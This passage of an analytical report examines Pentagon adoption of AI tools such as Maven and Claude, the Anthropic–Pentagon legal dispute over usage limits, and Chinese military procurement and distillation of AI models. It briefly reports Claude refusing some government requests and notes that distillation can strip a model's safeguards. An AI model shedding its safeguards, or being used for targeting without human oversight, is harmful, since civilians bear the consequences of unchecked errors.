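These numbers do not show that staff find the tools useful, because some staff have been told to use them. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring a product into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once. The official wanted to make people learn the skill.

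Users also disagree with the Pentagon about what the portal can do. The Pentagon says staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on it, but the official who worked much faster at home with Claude could not build any. The Pentagon and the official may mean different things by "agent". A user can set up an assistant inside the portal that fills in the same form every week. But the official also complained that the portal had no API, the connection through which one program can use another. Without one, an agent can prepare a reply, but a person still has to copy it into another program and send it.

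### What is known about Venezuela and Iran

Officials have spoken openly about Maven and its models. Stanley has described how it handles targets, and Michael has confirmed that the Pentagon moved Maven's work from Claude to other models. Claims about what Claude did in particular operations come mainly from the press.

Bloomberg (2026) reported in March that Maven, with Claude integrated, was widely used in American operations in Iran. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported the same month that the US command for the Middle East had used Anthropic's models in its bombing campaign, including for "target identification". This would have been after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to stop using them. That is plausible, since about a tenth of the classified work had still not moved off them by September.

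There is less evidence about Venezuela. CSIS cites reports that the Pentagon used Claude through a Palantir system in the capture of the former president, Nicolás Maduro, in early 2026. The reports do not specify which system, and CSIS does not say what the model did. It could have helped plan the raid or summarised documents beforehand.

Even in Iran, the fact that Maven contained Claude does not show that Claude chose a target. Image recognition may have found the target, and a person may have used the language model only to summarise reports about it. Anthropic itself may not know. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. His answer is consistent with the California court's finding that Anthropic cannot see the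 Pentagon's prompts. Only the Pentagon and its contractors have the records that could show how the military used Claude.

### Strategy, budget and results

The current policy dates from January 2026, when Hegseth told military leaders in a memorandum to make the Pentagon an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back". *Perilous Surrender*, a Savage Minds opinion piece critical of the policy, quotes the memorandum. The strategy's three parts are office work, intelligence and combat. Michael has said that combat is the main focus, according to Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*. But most of what the public can see is office work, such as a pilot the Pentagon launched in October that uses AI to manage the classification of sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage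 sensitive information*).

In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record", a formal programme with its own place in the budget. He wanted this done by the end of September. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, another system for managing battles, which is roughly a quarter of one per cent of a Pentagon budget of nearly a trillion dollars. Congress can change the request, and the money covers far more than language models. By May 2025, Palantir's contract for Maven had a ceiling of more than $1 billion, five times that of each agreement with a frontier AI firm. Palantir, which connects the models to military data, may therefore earn much more from this work than the companies that train them.

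Most of the evidence that the tools help comes from the people who build or promote them. The head of the Pentagon's GenAI task force, Captain Ryan Hetrick, said in November that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15. Another agent cut the time needed to write a report from 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk. These are large savings on particular tasks, but Hetrick gave no error rates, and checking a report may take much longer than writing it.

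In exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. But an exercise is easier than a war, and sensors and communications had also improved since 2003. The exercises took place largely before Palantir brought Claude to classified networks, so they are good evidence that joining up data and automating image analysis helps, but they do not show what frontier models add.

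According to CSIS, the 1,000 or more targets on the first day of the Iran campaign were ten times what was possible before Maven. This is a gain in speed, but judging accuracy would require counts of mistaken targets in this campaign and earlier ones.

The Pentagon is not well placed to check how the AI systems it buys perform. The Brennan Center, a New York law and policy institute, wrote in March 2026 that the Pentagon had sharply cut its central work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk of harm to civilians. It also questioned whether the Pentagon can get enough data from suppliers to monitor their systems, because many are proprietary. The office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts in February, according to the Government Accountability Office review of October 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace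 with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete by April. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

Maven is central to a plan to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the armed services. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had not set concrete goals for the plan or tracked its progress.

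## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over terms of use

For about two years, Anthropic's limits on how the military could use Claude caused no dispute. While they were in place, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop the limits. By March 2026 it had declared the company a risk to national security, and the two sides have been in court since.

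### The all-lawful-purposes clause

Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its policy for civilian customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The disagreement began when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. Pentagon officials wanted a clause letting the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Under such a clause, the supplier cannot object on contractual grounds to a use that a statute permits, or that the Pentagon's lawyers conclude it permits. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put the clause in every contract for AI services,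 so an exception for Anthropic would have violated that order.

Dario Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December to early March. Amodei defended the bans on using Claude for autonomous warfare and surveillance. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

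The argument about surveillance is an objection to the clause itself, because a promise to obey the law protects people only in cases the law covers. It would still apply to better models, while the argument about reliability would no longer apply once a model could do the job. Amodei told Michael that he was describing how the models behave, not second-guessing the Pentagon's military expertise. But Anthropic also told the court that dropping the two limits would contradict its deeply held values, so reliability was not its only concern.

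The Pentagon mainly argues that the government should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither has any say in who runs a software company. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot build its product into military systems and expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

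The Pentagon also worried that a commander under attack could not wait for a supplier to respond. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

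Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to its tools being used in that operation. But if Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, his complaint about a veto has some basis, because Anthropic would have decided during a crisis whether to waive its own rule.

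Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. In an internal memorandum published by The Information, Amodei dismissed that deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost the government's business. The eight companies that signed agreements in May accepted "lawful operational use", though at least one reportedly also obtained terms on human oversight and constitutional rights. The Pentagon was therefore willing to put some conditions in writing. But a promise to respect constitutional rights adds little to its obligations, because the law already requires that, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even where the law imposed none.

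### The ultimatum and the exclusion

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

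The two threats are hard to reconcile because one treats Anthropic as a danger to military systems and the other treats it as essential to them. Lin later cited this conflict as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. A defender of Hegseth could reply that the Pentagon needed Claude's abilities but distrusted the company that controlled them. However, according to the undisputed account of Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth did not say at the meeting that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering.

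Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon had requested. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. About an hour later, Hegseth announced he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

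The formal justification came after the announcements. On 2 March, one business day later, Michael completed a four-page memorandum on the risk, in which he described Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable threat. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That same morning Michael, who was still trying to buy from the company, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

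### Two statutes

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws. Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared attacks on the Pentagon's sensitive computer systems through their suppliers. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018. Both laws require a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but they define the risk differently.

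| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may cause the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage a covered IT product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
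| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

Both cases depended on the meaning of the last item in each list. "Subvert" implies hostility, and the word "adversary" reinforces this. "Manipulate" can imply hostility too, but it can also just mean to handle or control something.

### Why Anthropic won in California

Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic's contract terms gave it an "operational veto" and that this met the definition in section 3252. Lin rejected the argument because the statute concerns covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly. The government's lawyers replied that a company so opposed to the Pentagon's plans might turn to sabotage, but Lin found nothing to support that inference.

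The government had also changed its description of the danger. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, after the company explained that it had no access to deployed models, he wrote only about the risk in new versions. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only concern specific to Anthropic was whether it could trust the company.

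The procedure was also faulty. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but the government's records contained no evidence that anyone had considered one. An obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. Pentagon rules also require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael assessed it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He said a reorganisation had given his office this job, but the Pentagon had not amended the rule.

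Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings was the easiest part to decide, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin had suspended all the measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and her August ruling made the relief permanent. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

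### Why the Pentagon won in Washington

Anthropic challenged the FASCSA designation in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In April the judges refused to suspend it while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case and docket, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. The two formed the majority in September.

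Katsas's opinion began with the wording of the law. Anthropic argued that because "manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", it should also require bad intent. The majority disagreed and looked at what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of the supplier's reasons. It counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation of Claude's design and operation, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

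Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the dispute over the overseas operation persuaded the majority that the risk was real. Lin had found neither incident alarming, since Anthropic had helped to resolve the first and Amodei had confirmed that the company did not object to the use of its tools in the operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority in Washington asked only whether the Pentagon's worry was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. By that standard, past refusals can justify concern about future ones even if the supplier corrected them.

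Katsas did not claim that Anthropic had acted in bad faith. According to Steptoe, the majority did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. The two courts could therefore agree about Anthropic's intentions but reach opposite results on the statutes.

The majority's definition of manipulation is so broad that it covers every frontier AI firm, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Whether a supplier is excluded then depends mostly on the defence secretary's judgement of the risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the label would also apply to a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills. The majority answers that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing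 risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that Congress had passed FASCSA to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company openly building safety limits into its product is not that kind of threat. She argued that the ruling leaves a contractor to choose between agreeing to the secretary's demands and "being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk.

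Her reading fits the law's purpose better, though the words "any person", which Congress could have narrowed, give the majority's reading some support. Even a company with no hostile intent can supply software that fails when soldiers need it, but the Pentagon can deal with that by testing the software and declining to buy it. A designation also stops other contractors from using the product in their Pentagon work.

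### Whether the government punished speech

The difference between the statutes explains only part of the conflict. Both courts also had to decide whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, in violation of the First Amendment. The law and the facts on that question were much the same in both courts.

Both courts agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the government had taken action against it. They disagreed about the connection between the two. Lin cited the timing of the measures, which came the day after Amodei's public refusal, and the wording of the announcements. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

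Lin then concluded that the government had not shown it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. The government's lawyers had said that the company might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed, which suggests that accepting the clause would not have removed the danger the government cited.

The majority in Washington found "no causal connection" between the speech and the exclusion. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The history gives this view some support, since Amodei had called for AI regulation for years without losing government work, and the break came only after he rejected the term.

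It is harder to accept that the publicity played no part, because Michael's memorandum cites the company's conduct in the press. The contract dispute may well have been the main cause and the publicity a further one. The courts were also judging different measures. Lin reviewed the president's government-wide order and the ban on commercial dealings, which went far beyond what was needed to protect military software. The Washington case concerned only the FASCSA exclusion, which is easier to explain as a purchasing decision.

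The courts disagreed about fair procedure in a similar way. FASCSA normally gives a company notice and a chance to respond before it is excluded, but the Pentagon skipped this, citing urgency. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had not followed the required steps but called the error harmless because a response would not have changed Hegseth's mind, according to Mondaq (2026). Lin had concluded the opposite about section 3252. She thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that the company had access to deployed models. The majority's approach is awkward because an official's refusal to hear from a company matters less the more determined he is.

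### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have either the same three judges or the full court reconsider the ruling. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's four arguments. Anthropic contends that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach almost any government contractor. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the law's protections, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's own decisions on due process, and that the judges ignored plain evidence of retaliation. Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic warns in its petition that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

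The due process argument may be the most promising. On 18 August the same circuit had ruled for Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", because the government had shown no urgent need to list it without prior notice. Lin relied heavily on that decision. The majority in Anthropic's case pointed to real urgency, since the war with Iran began within days of the company's break with the Pentagon.

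The government answered on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the interest the case has attracted. Those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic during the case include former service secretaries and retired senior officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. AFPI says it filed the only brief supporting the government.

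Full courts rarely grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because the questions are new, one judge dissented and the ruling conflicts with the one in California. Samuel Morse agrees in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), published on 20 November. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings in the executive's favor. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote.

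### What contractors may not do, and what it cost

The restrictions still in force are much narrower than those Hegseth announced in February. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the designation under section 3252 and the ban on all commercial dealings. Under FASCSA, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to supply it or use it "as part of the performance of the contract". A company that builds radar for the Pentagon could not use Claude to write the radar's software if its contract contained the prohibition. It could probably still use Claude in an unrelated civilian division, though it would need to be able to show that the division was separate from the radar work.

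According to Mondaq, the prohibition applies to a contractor only after a Pentagon contracting officer gives written direction, for example by amending the contract. To apply the exclusion broadly, the Pentagon must also post a formal order in the government's online register of contractors, which it had not done by 19 October, according to Steptoe. Steptoe adds that the Pentagon has suggested that contractors may not use Claude on certain systems even outside contract work, which may exceed its legal powers. The National Law Review (2026) advises defence contractors to treat the order as active anyway. Many will probably do more than the law requires, because dropping one supplier is easier than proving which employee used which model for which job.

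The cost to Anthropic is uncertain. The company told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it to express doubts. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence.

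These are a litigant's own estimates, and they assume that the restrictions Lin later blocked would stay in force. The FASCSA exclusion alone should cost much less. Contractors have also suffered losses. Their trade associations told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said some members would have to rebuild products that contained Anthropic's technology.

### Whether the government compelled the company

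Anthropic never accepted the clause and kept both bans. The government excluded the company instead of carrying out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. That left open whether the government could use the law to force a developer to supply a model without its usage policy, or to train a new version that refuses less.

Anthropic also stayed in business. The government's lawyers cited its revenue growth in the spring and its rising valuation as signs that it had suffered little harm. Lin gave this little weight, because her injunction had suspended most of the measures since March. Without that protection the company might have fared much worse, so its survival may be due as much to the courts as to its own strength. But Anthropic grew even though the FASCSA designation remained in force throughout. A firm with mostly civilian customers can survive losing the Pentagon's business, but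 a small company that sells only to the military could not, and would probably have signed under the same threat.

The Pentagon got the clause from other companies, but it is unclear how much its treatment of Anthropic contributed. Hegseth said before the exclusion that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its deal on the day of the break, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain every agreement. That fear may affect future negotiations more. The trade associations told the court that their members fear similar action, and 38 people who work at major AI companies warned that the action against Anthropic would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers.

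The government's position was strong mainly because it could replace Claude with one of several comparable models, although the transition would be difficult. That position is weaker when one company has something the others lack. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. By then the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using Mythos, even though the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic was still in force.

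## How China's armed forces obtain AI from companies

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), often don't need an agreement with a model's developer, because several leading Chinese models are open-weight. The Pentagon, by contrast, needs a contract to get new versions of a closed model such as Claude, so Anthropic could try to set conditions.

The wider policy is military-civil fusion, which draws civilian firms and universities into military work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, traces it to 2007, when Hu Jintao was president. A policy from 1978 had instead encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. The government wants fusion to give the PLA access to civilian technology and expose the arms makers to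 competition. Officials have used the term less often in public in recent years, but the goals appear to be the same.

### From a tender to a closed network

Military-civil fusion can sound like a system of orders, but much of what outsiders can see of it is ordinary purchasing. A small AI project typically goes like this:

1. A military unit publishes a request for proposals on a procurement website. It describes what the software must do and often allows only three to six months for the work.
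2. Companies, universities and research institutes submit bids.
3. The unit chooses a winner and publishes an award notice.
4. The winner acts as the integrator. It takes an existing model, adapts it to the unit's task and data, and supplies the application and sometimes the servers.
5. The system runs on a closed military network.

A tender at Jiangnan Shipyard, a state-owned builder of commercial and naval ships, illustrates the middle steps, although the buyer was a company, not the army. PortNews reports that the yard received three bids in November 2026 for an AI platform to manage shipbuilding data. It provisionally chose the highest bid, 6.58 million yuan (about $986,000), from a subsidiary of the technology group Digital China, and allowed objections until 25 November. One losing bidder's name includes that of the yard's parent group.

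The developer of an open-weight model does not have to take part in any of these steps. Civilian companies can also use such a model without dealing with its developer. Airbnb and DoorDash, which both use Chinese models, told congressional investigators that they had never paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

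Chinese military researchers have used an American model in the same way. Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* describes ChatBIT, a tool for intelligence work built on an early version of Meta's Llama. Some of its developers were from the PLA's Academy of Military Science. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could do little to enforce them because the weights were public. ChatBIT may not have been much use to the PLA. Its developers trained it on only 100,000 military dialogues and did not say how they had measured its performance or whether it had entered service.

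A tender that names DeepSeek therefore shows that a unit wants the model, but not that DeepSeek helped. The US State Department has warned that the company supports China's military and intelligence operations, according to The Decoder's summary of a Reuters investigation. Procurement notices cannot confirm or refute that separate allegation.

Developers can also stop publishing their models' weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest model in its flagship Qwen series without publishing its weights. A military unit that wanted that version would have to get it from Alibaba, which is probably a small obstacle for the Chinese army and a much larger one for a foreign user.

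### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. Their definition of AI is broad enough to include virtual-reality platforms and smart manufacturing. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. The researchers investigated the 338 that had won two or more and sorted them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report any state ownership.

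About three-quarters of the 338 organisations were nontraditional vendors, and two-thirds of these vendors had started business after 2010. They won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. The state-owned enterprises with the most contracts were China Electronics Technology Group, China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, and Norinco.

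These results are compatible because there are many vendors and most win few contracts. Roughly 250 firms shared the 764 contracts, about three each. The 25 most successful organisations of any kind won 23% of all contracts, an average of about 26 each. The counting method also raises the conglomerates' totals, since the researchers credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent when the subsidiary named one.

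The conglomerates have other advantages that are harder to measure. They have worked with the PLA for decades, and they build many of the aircraft, ships and missiles that military AI has to work with. A start-up with good image-recognition software may need one of them to install it in a weapon. The data also exclude classified contracts, which probably go more often to suppliers that the PLA already trusts. But a small public contract can lead to invitation-only work, which some newcomers may go on to win.

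The label "nontraditional" depends on what companies disclose about themselves, and McFaul and colleagues think many of these firms almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the government. The researchers also cannot tell whether military-civil fusion brought the firms into the market.

The contracts are small. The 2,090 notices that state a value add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. That is roughly half the ceiling of Palantir's contract for Maven alone, though the missing classified contracts make any comparison of total spending unsafe. The number of notices is growing. The PLA published 1,039 between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about a fifth. (The study gives 16%, which does not match its own totals.)

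### What the army asks for

Requests for proposals usually describe the technology in more detail than award notices do, but they show only what a unit wanted, while award notices show that it chose a supplier. A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024.

PLA units wanted systems to support decision-making, software to combine data from many sensors, and tools to find American ships and submarines. One request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Other requests were for software to predict social unrest from news and social media, recognise people by the way they walk, or make and detect deepfakes.

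Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system. The budgets were small and the deadlines short, which suggests that many projects were experiments. The PLA is surprisingly frank about sensitive subjects in the requests, probably because it wants to reach commercial firms that it does not normally deal with. Outsiders cannot check the examples because the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually. The study also does not count requests by type of technology, so it cannot show what the PLA wants most.

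The main evidence on DeepSeek comes from Cheung and Lau (2025), *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a report from the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. Over six months in 2025, they found dozens of procurement documents that specified tools based on DeepSeek's models. They give no exact number, but the procurement site carries around 25,000 new notices a day, so this was a tiny share of what the PLA buys. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the largest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, builds its computing hardware mainly around Huawei chips and is allowed to work on classified projects.

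The newest collection of records appeared on 20 November 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. IANS describes several of the notices:

- In October 2024 the PLA wanted GLM, a model from the Beijing company Zhipu, for an office network.
- In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that would support development with both DeepSeek and Qwen.
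- A request for comments in May named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax, all of which had to work without internet access.
- A notice of 2 July asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions.

Another notice, dated 10 July, specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training environment for operations on computer networks. It called for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, had already described a March 2025 notice for a cyber range in Anhui Province that used the same two phrases. Both notices may belong to one project, so they should not be counted as independent evidence.

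The committees also say that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the unit and the company, but they do not say what anyone discussed. If they are right, Zhipu has direct contact with the PLA, unlike a developer whose model weights the PLA only downloads.

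Both chairmen are Republicans who want tighter rules on Chinese AI, as shown by the title of the Select Committee on the CCP's press release for the report, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Their 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Part of the evidence came from classified briefings (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026), so the public cannot examine it.

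Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the report "a bit handwavy" about the specific risks to American firms. That criticism does not apply to the procurement records, which resemble those CSET and Jamestown found. The Zhipu claim needs more caution because it rests on the committees' interpretation of visits that outsiders cannot investigate.

### What the army is known to use

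There is much less evidence of use. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau report that some pilot projects are under way and that a leading engineer at a state aircraft maker said his team used DeepSeek for research. Many civilian companies also use such models for this kind of office and laboratory work.

HotNews.ro's *Câini roboți și roiuri de drone cu inteligență artificială*, a Romanian account of a 2025 Reuters investigation, describes patents and tenders for robot dogs and drone swarms, along with Norinco's DeepSeek-equipped vehicle. Reuters could not establish whether companies had built all of these products, and a patent may never lead to a working system. The Pentagon demonstrates Maven in public, but China treats the extent of deployment as a state secret, so it may be using such systems even though no use has been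 confirmed.

### Training on the outputs of American models

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" AI model and trains a smaller "student" model to produce similar answers. The student needs much less computing power and can run on the developer's own machines. Companies often distill their own models, but the dispute is about using a competitor's outputs without permission. In written testimony to the select committee in April 2026, Mahmood said that Chinese developers use fraudulent accounts to query American models on a large scale.

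Military researchers use the technique too. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The Jamestown Foundation contributed some of the research, and its fellow Sunny Cheung analysed over 60 of the papers. Cheung says the researchers want to copy Western models' reasoning as well as their answers, because reasoning is harder to teach.

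The clearest military case is a paper from PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare. Its researchers thought outside models were unsuitable for classified information, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely within military networks. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, a fuller version of the same Reuters report, also reports that researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for monitoring social media.

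Both teacher models were well behind the frontier by the time Reuters published its review in July 2026. Some of the other papers describe distillation without naming an American teacher model. For example, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology used it to shrink an image-processing model until it could run on a drone. The smaller model may be more useful in combat than a chatbot trained on GPT-3.5, but it is not evidence that anyone took American technology.

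A model distilled from another acquires only some of the original's abilities. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation does not make a developer independent of frontier AI. Anthropic says it does not sell access to Claude in China. It also warns that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. That loss could be an advantage for an army that wants a model to refuse fewer requests.

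### The state's influence over companies

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. American politicians often cite such obligations. When the House inquiry opened, the select committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said Chinese AI companies could hand customer data to the government if it asked, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. *US warns of China AI, robot threat* reports that Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations made a similar argument at a congressional hearing. The law matters most when the security services want to use a company's data or employees, and it has little bearing on open-weight models.

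The Communist Party also has branches inside many private companies, and its rules call for one wherever at least three members work. Officials can use a branch to pass on the party's wishes, but its presence does not prove that the party decides what the company builds.

State money gives officials more concrete influence. The House report says state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading developers sustain heavy losses. A company with such backing has good reason to please officials even without orders. NDTV reports that central and local governments also direct subsidies and research funding towards models small enough for drones and satellites.

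Many Chinese companies want military work. The CSET study found 3,789 bidders for the 2,857 contracts in its data. Military sales can be more profitable than civilian ones, and registered suppliers may receive subsidies and a better reputation. Coercion is therefore a poor explanation for most of these contracts.

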